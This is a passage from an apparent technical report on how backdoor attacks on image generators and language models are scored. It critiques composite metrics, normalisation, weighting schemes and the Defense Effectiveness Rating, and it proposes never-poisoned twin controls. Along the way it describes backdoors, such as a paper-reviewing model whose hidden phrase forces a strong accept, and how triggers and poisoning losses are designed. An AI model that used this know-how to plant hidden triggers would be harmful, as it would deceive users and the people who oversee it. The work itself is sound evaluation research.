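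Li and colleagues use the name clean utility for a different measure. They backdoored a model that reviews scientific papers so that a hidden phrase makes it recommend a strong accept. Their clean utility is the share of its reviews, on papers without the phrase, that agree with GPT-4o's in content and verdict. It was 65% to 85% when the model had first learned to review on clean data. This measures agreement with a different model, whose own verdicts may be poor. Comparing the reviews with those the same model wrote before poisoning would show what the backdoor changed. A comparison with the conference's actual decisions would show whether the reviews were any good.

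A direct test of sameness is also available for text. The evaluator gives both models the same clean prompt and the same beginning of a reply, and compares the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the original and the backdoored model assign to each possible next token $v$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The result is zero when the probabilities are identical. Averaged over many positions, it can reveal small shifts that leave every benchmark answer unchanged. Like LPIPS, it doesn't measure whether a shift is harmful, but it can show where to look for harm. For the McDonald's backdoor, the evaluator could compute it separately for prompts about lunch, restaurants and nutrition, which a general benchmark would rarely cover.

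## How several metrics are turned into one score

An evaluation that follows the advice so far reports several metrics for each attack: success rate, preservation, clean accuracy, FID, LPIPS and perhaps a false trigger rate. One attack rarely scores best on all of them. Lin and colleagues report their metrics separately and conclude that no object-replacement attack does well on every metric. Someone who has to rank the attacks may want a composite score, a single number computed from several metrics.

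To compute a single score, the evaluator adjusts the metrics so that they all improve in the same direction, puts them on one scale, gives each a weight and combines the results. The other three steps can change the score as much as the weights do, although people argue mostly about the weights.

### Making higher mean better

An attacker wants a high success rate, PSR and clean accuracy, and a low FID, LPIPS and false trigger rate. In a score that ranks defences, a lower success rate must count as better.

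An evaluator can reverse a metric that runs from 0 to 1 by subtracting it from 1. FID has no upper limit, so the evaluator has to change its sign or take its reciprocal instead. A rise in FID from 18 to 20 lowers the score as much as a rise from 38 to 40 if the evaluator changes the sign, but about four times as much if the evaluator takes the reciprocal (own arithmetic).

Reciprocals cause more trouble with metrics that can come close to zero. In the object-replacement test, TI had an LPIPS of 0.0055, and the other four attacks had between 0.1745 and 0.5877. The reciprocals, calculated for this report, are 182 for TI and 1.7 to 5.7 for the others. TI would score highest on almost any composite that included these reciprocals, because its clean images are nearly identical to the original model's and taking the reciprocal exaggerates differences between values close to zero.

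### Putting the metrics on one scale

Raw values can be averaged only if they share a unit. Success rate and PSR are both percentages, so they can at least be added. LPIPS varies by about 0.6 across the five attacks and the success rate by 56.5 points, so LPIPS would have almost no effect on a raw sum.

Min-max rescaling gives the best method 1 and the worst 0. For a metric where lower is better, the rescaled value is

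$$s = \frac{x_{\max}-x}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a method is from the average of all the methods, and a ratio compares it with the unattacked model:

$$s = \frac{\bar x - x}{\sigma} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s = \frac{x_0}{x}$$

The table shows the results of applying all three to the FIDs from the object-replacement test, as calculated for this report. The ratio is only illustrative and uses Chen's FID of 19.7 for the original Stable Diffusion v1.5.

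| Method | FID | Min-max, all five | Min-max without DB | z-score | Ratio to original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| BadT2I (object) | 17.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| TI | 18.44 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| TPA (Rickrolling) | 19.25 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| DB | 38.25 | 0.00 | – | −2.00 | 0.52 |

TPA's rescaled FID is 0.92 when DB is in the comparison and 0 when it isn't, although TPA's images are the same in both cases. Min-max scaling always uses the full range from 0 to 1, even if the methods barely differ. Without DB, a gap of 1.58 FID points and a gap of almost 80 percentage points between TPA's and EvilEdit's preservation rates both become a gap of 1.

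Z-scores also depend on the other methods, and they limit how much a very bad result can count. Among five methods, no z-score of this kind can be below −2. DB is already at that limit, so its score would hardly change if its FID were 380 instead of 38. About half of all z-scores are negative, so they can't be combined with the geometric or harmonic means discussed below.

A ratio to the unattacked model's score doesn't change when someone adds or removes a method, but it is only meaningful if a score of zero means none of what the metric measures, which isn't true of CLIP scores on clean prompts. BiBadDiff had largely stopped following prompts but still scored 13.87, about half of what an intact model gets, so the ratio would imply that it kept half of the original's quality. Ratios don't work for attack success either. The unattacked model almost never draws a cat when asked for a dog,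 so its attack success is close to zero, and dividing by it gives huge and unstable ratios.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by fixing both ends of the scale before testing any attacks. For FID, the original model's value could count as 1, and the value at which people call most images spoiled could count as 0. Choosing these endpoints requires judgement, but they don't change when the evaluator adds a new attack to the comparison.

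### What a weight does

In a weighted sum, the evaluator multiplies each rescaled metric $s_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

A weight says how much of one metric the evaluator will give up for another, but only in rescaled units. If min-max divided metric $i$ by its range $R_i$ and metric $j$ by $R_j$, then one raw point of $i$ is worth

$$\frac{w_i/R_i}{w_j/R_j}$$

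raw points of $j$. Across the five attacks, the success rate judged by GPT-4o has a range of 56.5 points and PSR a range of 79.75. With equal weights, one point of success is therefore worth 1.41 points of preservation. For FID and success rate, equal weights make one FID point worth 2.7 points of success when DB is included and 36 when it isn't (own arithmetic). FID may vary by 0.37 between measurements of one attack, as the two values in Chen's paper suggested. At the second exchange rate, that variation alone would be worth 13 points of success.

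Weights on unscaled metrics are even harder to read. Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Trigger Where It Hurts*, present Sensitron, a system that designs triggers for text models, and it ranks candidate triggers by

$$R = \lambda\cdot\text{AttackScore} - (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{PPL}$$

PPL is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is low for natural sentences. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.7 to give priority to the attack. But when the target is a particular text, AttackScore is the likelihood that the model produces it, which can't exceed 1, so the attack contributes at most 0.7 to the score. By my calculation, a rise of 2.3 points in perplexity cancels that. Perplexity varies by far more than this between ordinary sentences, so it dominates the ranking despite its smaller weight, unless the code rescales the two terms, which the paper doesn't mention.

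### How far a high value may make up for a low one

A weighted sum lets a method make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere. This property is known as compensation, and the evaluator controls it by choosing how to aggregate. The common choices belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_r = \left(\sum_k w_k s_k^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

With $r=1$, this is the arithmetic mean, so a high value on one metric can fully compensate for a low value on another. As $r$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $r=-1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $r$ goes to $-\infty$, the result approaches the lowest of the values, and in the limit higher values on the other metrics no longer raise the score.

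The next table combines the success rate judged by GPT-4o with PSR, at equal weight and without rescaling, since both are percentages (own arithmetic).

| Method | ASR | PSR | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lower of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EvilEdit | 61.10 | 85.25 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| BadT2I (object) | 40.30 | 82.19 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 54.1 | 40.3 |
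| TI | 88.70 | 30.34 | 59.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 | 30.3 |
| DB | 51.30 | 60.22 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| TPA (Rickrolling) | 96.80 | 5.50 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 5.5 |

EvilEdit leads in every column. BadT2I is second by the arithmetic and geometric means, but DB is second by the harmonic mean. DB's two values are close together, so its score hardly depends on the aggregator, while BadT2I's harmonic mean is seven points lower than its arithmetic mean. The two methods tie when $r$ is about −0.6. There is no reason to prefer an $r$ of −0.5 to one of −0.7, so the evidence doesn't show which method is second.

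With equal weights, a point of either metric counts the same only in the arithmetic mean. In the geometric mean, a small gain in the lower value raises the score more than the same gain in the higher value, by a factor equal to the ratio of the two. For TPA, one more point of preservation would raise the score as much as 17.6 more points of success. The harmonic mean squares that ratio, so even with equal weights, one point of preservation would count as much as about 310 points of success (own arithmetic).

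The original Stable Diffusion, which has no backdoor, would have a success rate near 0 and a PSR of perhaps 84, if it draws these scenes about as well as it draws scenes from clean prompts. Its arithmetic mean would be 42, not far below TPA's 51, while its geometric and harmonic means would be close to 0. The arithmetic mean of these two metrics can therefore be fairly high even when the attack fails completely.

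Research on model editing and concept erasure has the same difficulty, because a method that changes nothing preserves everything. Evaluations of ROME, a 2022 method for rewriting single facts in a language model, use the harmonic mean of three rates: how often the model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one, how often it does so when the question is reworded, and how often the correct answer still has the higher probability for similar subjects. The evaluation of MACE, a 2024 method for removing concepts from image generators, uses a similar score that covers the erased concept, its synonyms and unrelated concepts. A method that leaves the model unchanged scores low on both. A harmonic mean of attack success and preservation would likewise give a low score to an attack that changes nothing, so it is a better default than the arithmetic mean, though using it is still a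 choice.

None of these means can replace the joint score $J$ described earlier, which is calculated from the results for each image. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough substitute, 52% for EvilEdit, but the product equals $J$ only if the scene is preserved equally often in images with and without the cat.

### A stealth score for text triggers

Zhao and colleagues also use a composite to report their results. Their attack stealthiness (AS) measures how inconspicuous a trigger is in a text. If $X$ is the original text, $X'$ the text with the trigger and $E$ a network that converts sentences into vectors, then

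$$\text{AS} = \frac12\left(1-\frac{\text{PPL}(X')}{\text{PPL}(X)}\right)_+ + \frac12\,\text{sim}\big(E(X),E(X')\big)$$

The first half of the score measures fluency and the second measures meaning. The plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The only reason given for using two halves is to balance fluency against meaning.

The formula gives an AS of 0.5 when a trigger changes nothing, although according to the paper AS approaches 1 when a trigger is very hard to notice. With no change, the two perplexities are equal, so the first half of the formula is 0, and the similarity is 1, which brings the score to 0.5 (own arithmetic). A score above 0.5 requires the trigger to make the text more predictable. One example in the paper adds "with strategic timing" to a sentence about a new product and has an AS of 0.87. Even with perfect similarity, those three words would have to cut perplexity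 by 74%, which is implausible. The published scores probably come from a different formula, perhaps one with the perplexity ratio inverted.

Setting negative values to 0 also hides differences. A trigger that raises perplexity by 10% and one that raises it tenfold both get 0 for fluency. In another example, the trigger is a string of meaningless letters, which should also get 0 for fluency. Its AS would then come only from meaning, which makes up half the score. Yet its AS is 0.50, which would require the letters to leave the sentence's vector almost unchanged.

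A reader can catch such problems in a minute, without any data, by calculating the composite score for a few trivial cases, such as an unchanged input, a destroyed input and a perfect result.

### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Researchers who study backdoors in image classifiers have a composite in regular use. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) to compare methods that try to remove a backdoor from a trained model:

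$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{ACC})+1}{2}$$

$\Delta\text{ASR}$ is the drop in attack success after the defence, and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ is the drop in the classifier's accuracy on clean images, both as fractions. Adding 1 and halving puts the result between 0 and 1. A defence that lowers attack success from 100% to 0% without reducing accuracy scores 1.

In this rating, a one-point drop in attack success offsets a one-point drop in accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 0 but also lowers accuracy by 90 points scores $(1-0.9+1)/2=0.55$, so it ranks above doing nothing.

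The relative weight of the metrics matters in real results as well. These results come from Zhu's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. All values are percentages. The names in the second column are attacks on classifiers.

| Defence | Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after | DER |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural Cleanse | WaNet | 92.80 → 92.80 | 98.90 → 98.90 | 50.00 |
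| Neural Cleanse | Input-aware | 94.03 → 94.11 | 98.35 → 98.98 | 50.00 |
| ABL | SIG | 84.49 → 48.06 | 97.87 → 0.00 | 80.72 |
| Fine-tuning | Trojan | 93.47 → 92.59 | 99.99 → 35.50 | 81.80 |
| FT-SAM | SIG | 84.49 → 91.16 | 97.87 → 0.80 | 98.53 |

After ABL, the classifier is wrong more often than right, while fine-tuning leaves a good classifier whose backdoor still works a third of the time. Their DERs differ by about one point, although hardly anyone would consider the two models equally good. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label, other than the attacker's, would be right 10% of the time. A defense that turned the average backdoored model in these tests into such a classifier would have a DER of 57 (own arithmetic).

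A weak attack also limits how high the DER can go. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, one version of BadNets succeeded only 27.81% of the time before any defence, so no defence could score above 63.9. FT-SAM, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, removed nearly all of the attack's success and scored 60.99. A DER of 61 is close to the maximum for this attack but would be poor against WaNet. DERs for different attacks are therefore not comparable, and averages over several attacks mix different scales.

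Zhu's team added the two maxima because accuracy or attack success "rarely" rises after a defence. In their own CIFAR-10 results, though, FT-SAM raises accuracy for four of the ten attacks, by 6.17 and 6.67 points in two of them. The maxima keep the rating at or below 1 (the result for SIG would otherwise be 1.02), but a seven-point gain in accuracy then counts the same as no change. The rating also doesn't fall when a backdoor gets stronger, as happened slightly with Neural Cleanse and the Input-aware attack.

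The average score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after the formula is applied. The table's average for FT-SAM is 96.62, which is what the formula gives for the average accuracy and average attack success. The average of the ten ratings is 96.39 (own arithmetic). The first figure is higher because averaging first lets the gains on two attacks cancel losses on others before the maximum removes those gains.

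Despite these problems, researchers still use the rating. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026, ICML) reports an average DER of 0.93 for its detector, against 0.83 for the best earlier method. Its tests use models from *BackdoorBench*, a collection for which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 11,492 pairings of an attack and a defence, so many that a single score is appealing.

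A detector leaves the model unchanged and rejects inputs whose suspicion score passes a threshold. To compare detectors fairly with other defences, Keenan and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest DER. A detector that rejects nothing scores 0.5, so this procedure never gives a detector less than that. A defence that changes the model can score lower. ABL scored 0.124 against one attack on CIFAR-10, which means it lost at least 75 percentage points of accuracy. If every result below 0.5 counted as 0.5, ABL's average over the seven attacks on that dataset would rise from 0.551 to 0.646 (own arithmetic). Finding the best threshold also requires examples with the trigger, which a defender doesn't normally have. For practical use, Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by the share of trusted inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.

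At the threshold with the highest DER, catching another 1% of triggered inputs just offsets rejecting another 1% of clean ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs contain the trigger. A change that catches another 6% of triggered inputs but rejects another 5% of clean ones raises DER by 0.005. It stops 60 more attacks and rejects about 50,000 more clean inputs (own arithmetic). That trade-off may be acceptable for a system that unlocks doors but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

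### The never-poisoned twin

DER counts the drop in accuracy as a loss caused by removing the backdoor. In *TARE*, a preprint from October, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue that this drop also includes accuracy the defence would take from any model. To separate the two, they use the trigger-free control described earlier, which they call a never-poisoned twin and train with the same recipe, schedule and random seed as the backdoored model. The evaluator runs the same defence on the twin and records how much accuracy it loses. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

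BackdoorBench's software does not allow training without poisoned images, so most of the twins were trained with up to ten. The team used a twin only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. Training with no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

The table shows results for five defences against BadNets on CIFAR-10, averaged over 11 training runs. A negative accuracy loss means that accuracy rose. We calculated the loss shown for fine-pruning by adding two other published values.

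| Defence | How it works | Reported cost (points) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | Trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean images don't use, then fine-tunes | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | Unlearns the backdoor with adversarially altered images | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | Unlearns it by a related method | 3.85 | 5.70 |

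SAU reduces accuracy almost twice as much in a model without a backdoor as in a backdoored one. This matters to anyone who runs a defence as a precaution. If one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, SAU will reduce accuracy by 2.69 points on average and fine-tuning by 0.14 (own arithmetic), a much wider gap than the one between the reported losses.

Xu and colleagues attribute the fact that some defences seem to improve accuracy to undertraining in the attacked models. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate, the size of each training step, gradually over 100 passes through the data. For three of its sixteen attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the settings schedule the first reduction for pass 100, when training ends, so the learning rate never falls and the models end up undertrained. Fine-tuning then supplies some of the missing training, and accuracy rises.

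To test this explanation, the team trained twins for WaNet and BadNets with both schedules, 11 runs each, and changed nothing else. They applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to every twin and averaged the three tares.

| Twin of | Learning rate | Accuracy before the defence (%) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WaNet | Never falls (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.18 | +0.78 |
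| BadNets | Falls gradually (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

The sign followed the schedule in 131 of the 132 combinations of run and defence. None of these models had a working backdoor, so backdoor removal can't explain the gains. The experiment is convincing because the effect reverses in both directions, and the team wrote down the expected signs before running the swapped versions.

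The same mechanism may explain the two large gains in Zhu's table, which occurred on the two victim models with the lowest accuracy. FT-SAM raised both from about 84.5% to around 91%. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, victim models' accuracies spanned 31 points before fine-tuning and NAD, but were within 3.5 points of each other afterwards. A defence that always ends near the same accuracy will seem to harm a good model and help a poor one.

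DER's maximum turns every gain into a zero, which hides this pattern. Xu's team calculated the rating for five defences on the leaderboard. The maximum removed a gain in 13 of the 15 results for the three undertrained attacks, and in none of the 25 results for five attacks with the normal training schedule and healthy victim models. If the rating had kept the sign of each change, a reader could have seen that the gains clustered in three attacks and asked what those attacks had in common.

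Xu's team read 48 papers on defences in full. Two of them use these victim models to claim that a backdoor can be removed without losing accuracy. One of the two, on a method called CGD, reports a 3.4% improvement in accuracy for WaNet. Xu's team ran CGD's code on a matching model that had never been poisoned, and its accuracy rose 2.43 points with the faulty schedule but fell 0.41 points with the corrected one. Only one person classified the 48 papers, so the count is less certain than the experimental results.

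A low starting accuracy barely changes how defences rank against a single attack, because all the defences start from the same victim and every measured accuracy loss shifts by the same amount. When the team calculated DER from a properly trained reference instead, none of the 28 pairs of defences changed places. Retraining the WaNet victim with the corrected schedule changed the order of three pairs, but none of those three differences was consistent across runs. A low starting accuracy has more effect on averages over several attacks and on claims that a defence improves on the undefended model. The maximum can also create ties within one attack, since two defences that remove the backdoor equally well get the same DER even if one raises accuracy by one point and the other by three.

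Subtracting the tare (the accuracy the clean twin loses under the same defence) from the victim's reported accuracy loss doesn't isolate the loss caused by removing the backdoor, because the two models start from different accuracies. Across seven defences against BadNets, the victim lost 2.34 points on average and the twin lost 1.98, a difference of 0.36. The twin was already 2.06 points ahead before the defences, so it finished 2.42 points ahead. The team shows that the data can't determine how much of the initial gap to count as loss from removal, and reports both 0.36 and 2.42.

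This evidence all comes from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The preprint also includes an exploratory test on language models but bases no claim on it. Neither set of results shows how large the tare would be for an image generator. The control is still easy to apply to image generators. For EvilEdit, the twin is the official Stable Diffusion, so an evaluator can run the defence on that model and measure FID, clean accuracy and LPIPS before and after. LPIPS probably needs the control most, because a defence that retrains the network will change its pictures whether or not the network had a backdoor.

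## Where the weights come from, and what would justify them

Suppose an evaluator combines attack success with clean-prompt fidelity like this:

$$Q = w\cdot\text{ASR} + (1-w)\cdot F$$

$F$ is the fidelity metric, for example clean accuracy, and both metrics are percentages. With $w=0.7$, a point of attack success adds 0.7 to the score and a point of clean accuracy adds 0.3, so one point of success is worth $0.7/0.3\approx2.33$ points of accuracy. If a new version of an attack gains three points of success and loses seven points of accuracy, its score stays the same. Whoever picks 0.7 therefore needs a reason to consider the two versions equally good.

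As with FID in the previous section, the exchange rate depends on the scale. The table shows what a weight of 0.7 means for the object-replacement test by Lin and colleagues, first with raw percentages and then after min-max rescaling (own calculation). The DB attack has by far the lowest clean accuracy.

| Scale | Weight on attack success | Points of clean accuracy that one point of success is worth |
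|---|---:|---:|
| Raw percentages | 0.7 | 2.33 |
| Min-max, all five attacks | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Min-max, without DB | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The rate changes by a factor of about 45 while the printed weight stays the same, so a coefficient alone doesn't show how important a metric is. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a guide to economic and social indices published with the OECD in 2008, likewise says that the weights in a weighted sum are trade-offs between indicators, although people usually choose them as measures of importance.

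Weights can represent importance only if the scoring method doesn't let a high value on one metric make up for a low value on another. A weighted vote meets this condition. For each pair of attacks, the evaluator adds up the weights of the metrics on which each attack does better, and the attack with the larger total wins. Rescaling a metric can't change the result, but the size of a lead no longer counts. With equal weights on attack success, preservation and clean accuracy, TPA beats EvilEdit by two metrics to one, even though it leads by only 0.4 points in clean accuracy and preserves almost nothing of the requested scene.

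### Nominal weight and actual influence

People may also expect a metric with a large weight to have a large influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, tested this on six published indices. They define a variable's influence as the share by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one could hold that variable fixed:

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

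Here $y$ is the index and $x_i$ the variable. If their relationship is a straight line, $\eta_i^2$ is the square of their correlation.

Their first example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have 49 times the influence. Standardising the variables fixes this, but correlations can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has nearly three times the influence of publications, and a researcher could fairly complain that research hardly counts.

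In real indices too, a component's weight can differ from its influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights between 11% and 33%, but all four had about the same influence because they were strongly correlated. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components with identical weights had influences of 67% and 9%. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues also calculated which weights would produce the importance the developers had declared. For four of the five, no set of positive weights could produce it.

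The five object-replacement attacks are an extreme case, because attack success and preservation have a correlation of −0.90. The plain average of the two has a correlation of 0.76 with preservation and −0.40 with attack success (own arithmetic). Success has half the weight, yet attacks that succeed more often tend to have a lower average, because preservation varies more. With a weight of 0.7 on success, the correlations become 0.86 with success and −0.55 with preservation. Five attacks are very few, but a strong trade-off between two metrics will tend to have this effect in larger sets too. Paruolo's team suggests not aggregating components when the trade-offs between them are important.

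*Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes an algebraic correction that makes each standardised indicator's share of the variance match the weight chosen for it in advance. This suits an index whose weights are meant to be shares of influence. But variances and correlations depend on which attacks are compared, so adding a sixth backdoor attack would change how much preservation a point of success is worth. A well-justified exchange rate between the two shouldn't change because another attack was added. Influence is therefore more useful for checking a finished score than for setting its weights.

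### Equal weights

*Rank-optimal weighting* (2016), a study of the OECD's Better Life Index, notes that the weights of social indices are typically equal and only briefly justified. Readers can easily reproduce equal weights, and an author can't tune them to favour a new method. But the European Commission's handbook warns that they can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement.

The weights also depend on how many metrics each property has. Lin's object-replacement test has nine metrics, excluding running time and data use. Three measure whether the target appears, one measures preservation, and five concern clean prompts. A plain average gives these properties 33%, 11% and 56% of the weight. Averaging within each property first gives each a third (own arithmetic). An author could make clean-prompt fidelity count for more by reporting KID alongside FID, without changing any stated weight.

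Correlated metrics can measure different things, so correlation alone is not enough reason to remove one. The handbook's example is two 2003 indicators, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88, but they may measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, FID and the clean CLIP score both get worse when an image model breaks down, but only the CLIP score depends on the prompts.

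### Weights from experts

In budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the metrics, and the average allocations become the weights. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the metrics in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Five metrics require ten comparisons. Four would be enough to determine the weights, but the extra ones expose contradictions, such as putting A above B, B above C and C above A.

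Both methods ask how important a metric is in general, which has no sensible answer. Clean accuracy matters a great deal if the attacks range from 20% to 84%, and hardly at all if they range from 83% to 84%. Swing weighting includes the range in the question. It builds on the decision theory that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). With invented answers, it could go like this for the five attacks:

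1. The experts imagine an attack with the worst value on every metric: 40.3% success, 5.5% preservation and 70.87% clean accuracy.
2. They choose the metric they would most like to raise to its best value and give that improvement 100 points. Suppose they choose success, which would rise to 96.8%.
3. They rate the other improvements against it. Suppose they give 80 points for raising preservation to 85.25%, and 30 for raising clean accuracy to 84.27%.
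4. The evaluator divides by the total of 210, which gives weights of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14.

Clean accuracy has the smallest weight, but one percentage point of it is worth about 1.3 points of success, because its weight of 30 is spread over a range of only 13.4 percentage points. Without DB, the range would be 1.26, and the experts would have to lower the weight from 30 to about 3 to stay consistent (own arithmetic). The evaluator can check the experts' answers by asking them about a specific trade, such as whether they would give up 10 points of clean accuracy for 13 points of success.

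The handbook recommends choosing experts who know the whole subject over specialists in one indicator, and asking ordinary voters about the broadest political choices. A specialist in image metrics can explain what a two-point rise in FID looks like, but people who would use the model and suffer the damage can better judge how bad a working backdoor is compared with uglier pictures. The handbook also warns that experts may give more weight to problems they consider urgent than to those they consider important.

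Different methods can give the same indicators quite different weights. The handbook compares several methods on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Factor analysis, a statistical method, gave technology exports 6% of the weight, and the analytic hierarchy process gave them 21%. Finland came first or tied for first with every method, but Norway's rank ranged from fifth to sixteenth.

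### Weights from the data

Some evaluators prefer to derive the weights statistically, since this seems to remove personal judgement. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted combination of metrics that varies most across the methods. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights do not reflect the purpose of the index, and the handbook adds that they correct for overlap between indicators but do not measure importance.

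For the five attacks, the first principal component of standardised attack success and preservation accounts for 95% of their variance, and its two coefficients are equal in size but opposite in sign (own arithmetic). Using this component as the score would raise an attack's score for producing the cat but wrongly lower it for keeping the beach. The handbook's worked example squares the coefficients, which here would remove the minus sign and leave equal weights.

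Entropy weighting gives more weight to metrics on which the methods differ more. For metric $k$, the evaluator divides each method's value by the total for all $n$ methods, which gives the shares $p_{ik}$, and then calculates

$$e_k = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_i p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1-e_k}{\sum_j (1-e_j)}$$

If all methods have the same value on a metric, $e_k$ is 1 and the metric gets no weight. For the five attacks, the weights are 0.19 for success, 0.80 for preservation and 0.01 for clean accuracy (own arithmetic). Preservation gets the most weight largely because TPA scored only 5.5% on it. Clean accuracy gets almost none because most of the attacks did about equally well on it, and it would get just as little if they had all done equally badly.

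Entropy weighting gives a low weight to any metric whose values are nearly equal across methods, because such a metric can't help to separate them. This adjustment is unnecessary in a weighted sum with fixed scales, where nearly equal values add nearly the same amount to every score. Lowering the weight of clean accuracy for this reason would also shrink the penalty for a future attack that damages it.

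A third approach, called benefit of the doubt, gives each method the weights that favor it most. As the handbook notes, nobody can then complain about unfair weights. But if any non-negative weights are allowed, every attack except DB ties for first place among the five on success, preservation and clean accuracy (own arithmetic).

### Weights from people's choices

Asking people how important something is doesn't reliably show what they would give up for it. Conjoint analysis, which the handbook describes as a common tool in market research, infers this from their choices. An evaluator could show people sample images from two models, ask which model they would rather use, and fit

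$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{ak}-x_{bk})\right)}$$

where $x_{ak}$ is the value of metric $k$ for model $a$. The ratio of two coefficients is an exchange rate. If a point of clean accuracy has a coefficient of 0.10 and a point of FID has −0.05, people will accept an FID two points higher in return for one more point of accuracy. The weights inside LPIPS also come from people's choices.

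Asking people to choose between outcomes is the best source of weights for comparing different kinds of damage to clean images, because the choices resemble the real one. It takes many participants, and the results depend on who they are, how the evaluator frames the questions and what form of preference function the evaluator assumes. Its main limit is that people can only express preferences they have. Ordinary users want an attack success rate of zero, so their choices can't show how much fidelity an attacker should sacrifice to raise that rate.

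### Coefficients in a training loss

Papers on backdoors do contain explicit weights for attack success and fidelity, but in the training loss. Rickrolling, the project by Struppek and colleagues behind TPA, used the same form of loss as MELT, the utility term plus $\beta$ times the backdoor term, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. Lin and colleagues list both coefficients for several attacks. Rickrolling has 0.1 for the backdoor and 1 for utility, BadT2I has 0.5 for each, and EvilEdit has 1 for each. These coefficients are poor evidence of how much each project prioritized the backdoor over clean prompts. In the object-replacement test, TPA had the highest success rate even though its backdoor weight was a tenth of its utility weight, and BadT2I, with equal weights, had the lowest.

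Struppek's team tested how much $\beta$ matters by training five encoders for each value. ImageNet accuracy in the table is the share of photographs that the backdoored text encoder classifies correctly when paired with CLIP's original image encoder.

| $\beta$ | Target CLIP score | FID | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 18.99 | 17.67 | 69.28 |
| 0.05 | 30.57 | 17.53 | 69.21 |
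| 0.1 | 30.79 | 17.54 | 69.24 |
| 1 | 31.54 | 16.85 | 69.03 |
| 5 | 32.11 | 16.39 | 65.77 |
| 10 | 32.09 | 140.91 | 8.75 |

Raising $\beta$ twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1, barely changes the results. If $\beta$ expressed how much the attacker valued success, an attacker who valued it twenty times as much would get almost the same model. The results probably change so little because the encoder can satisfy both terms at once, so there is little trade-off between them in this range. Outside this range, either the backdoor fails or the encoder breaks down.

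The two terms also measure different things from the evaluation metrics. In Rickrolling, both terms are similarities between text encodings, while a success rate counts images. Coefficients that balance the terms during training therefore don't show how to weight the metrics in a score. Only the ratio of the coefficients affects the balance, so BadT2I's 0.5 and 0.5 give the same balance as EvilEdit's 1 and 1.

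Another run set $\beta=0$, which removes the backdoor term. Its FID was 17.68, compared with 17.05 for the original encoder, although in theory this training leaves the encoder unchanged. The training itself therefore changed the encoder slightly, perhaps through the optimiser's weight decay, and the small rise in FID at $\beta=0.1$ may have nothing to do with the backdoor. For this attack, an encoder trained with $\beta=0$ is a better trigger-free control than the original.

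### Weights from a threat model

The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises developers to choose a weighting method that fits the goals of the index. For an attack, those goals follow from the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants and can do. A threat model can sometimes directly specify how much fidelity on clean prompts the attacker would give up for a given gain in attack success.

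Take an attacker who publishes a backdoored model and hopes that people will use it. Let $f$ be its clean-prompt fidelity, $S(f)$ the probability that someone who considers the model adopts it, and $A$ the attack success rate. If everyone who adopts it generates the same number of triggered images, the expected harm is

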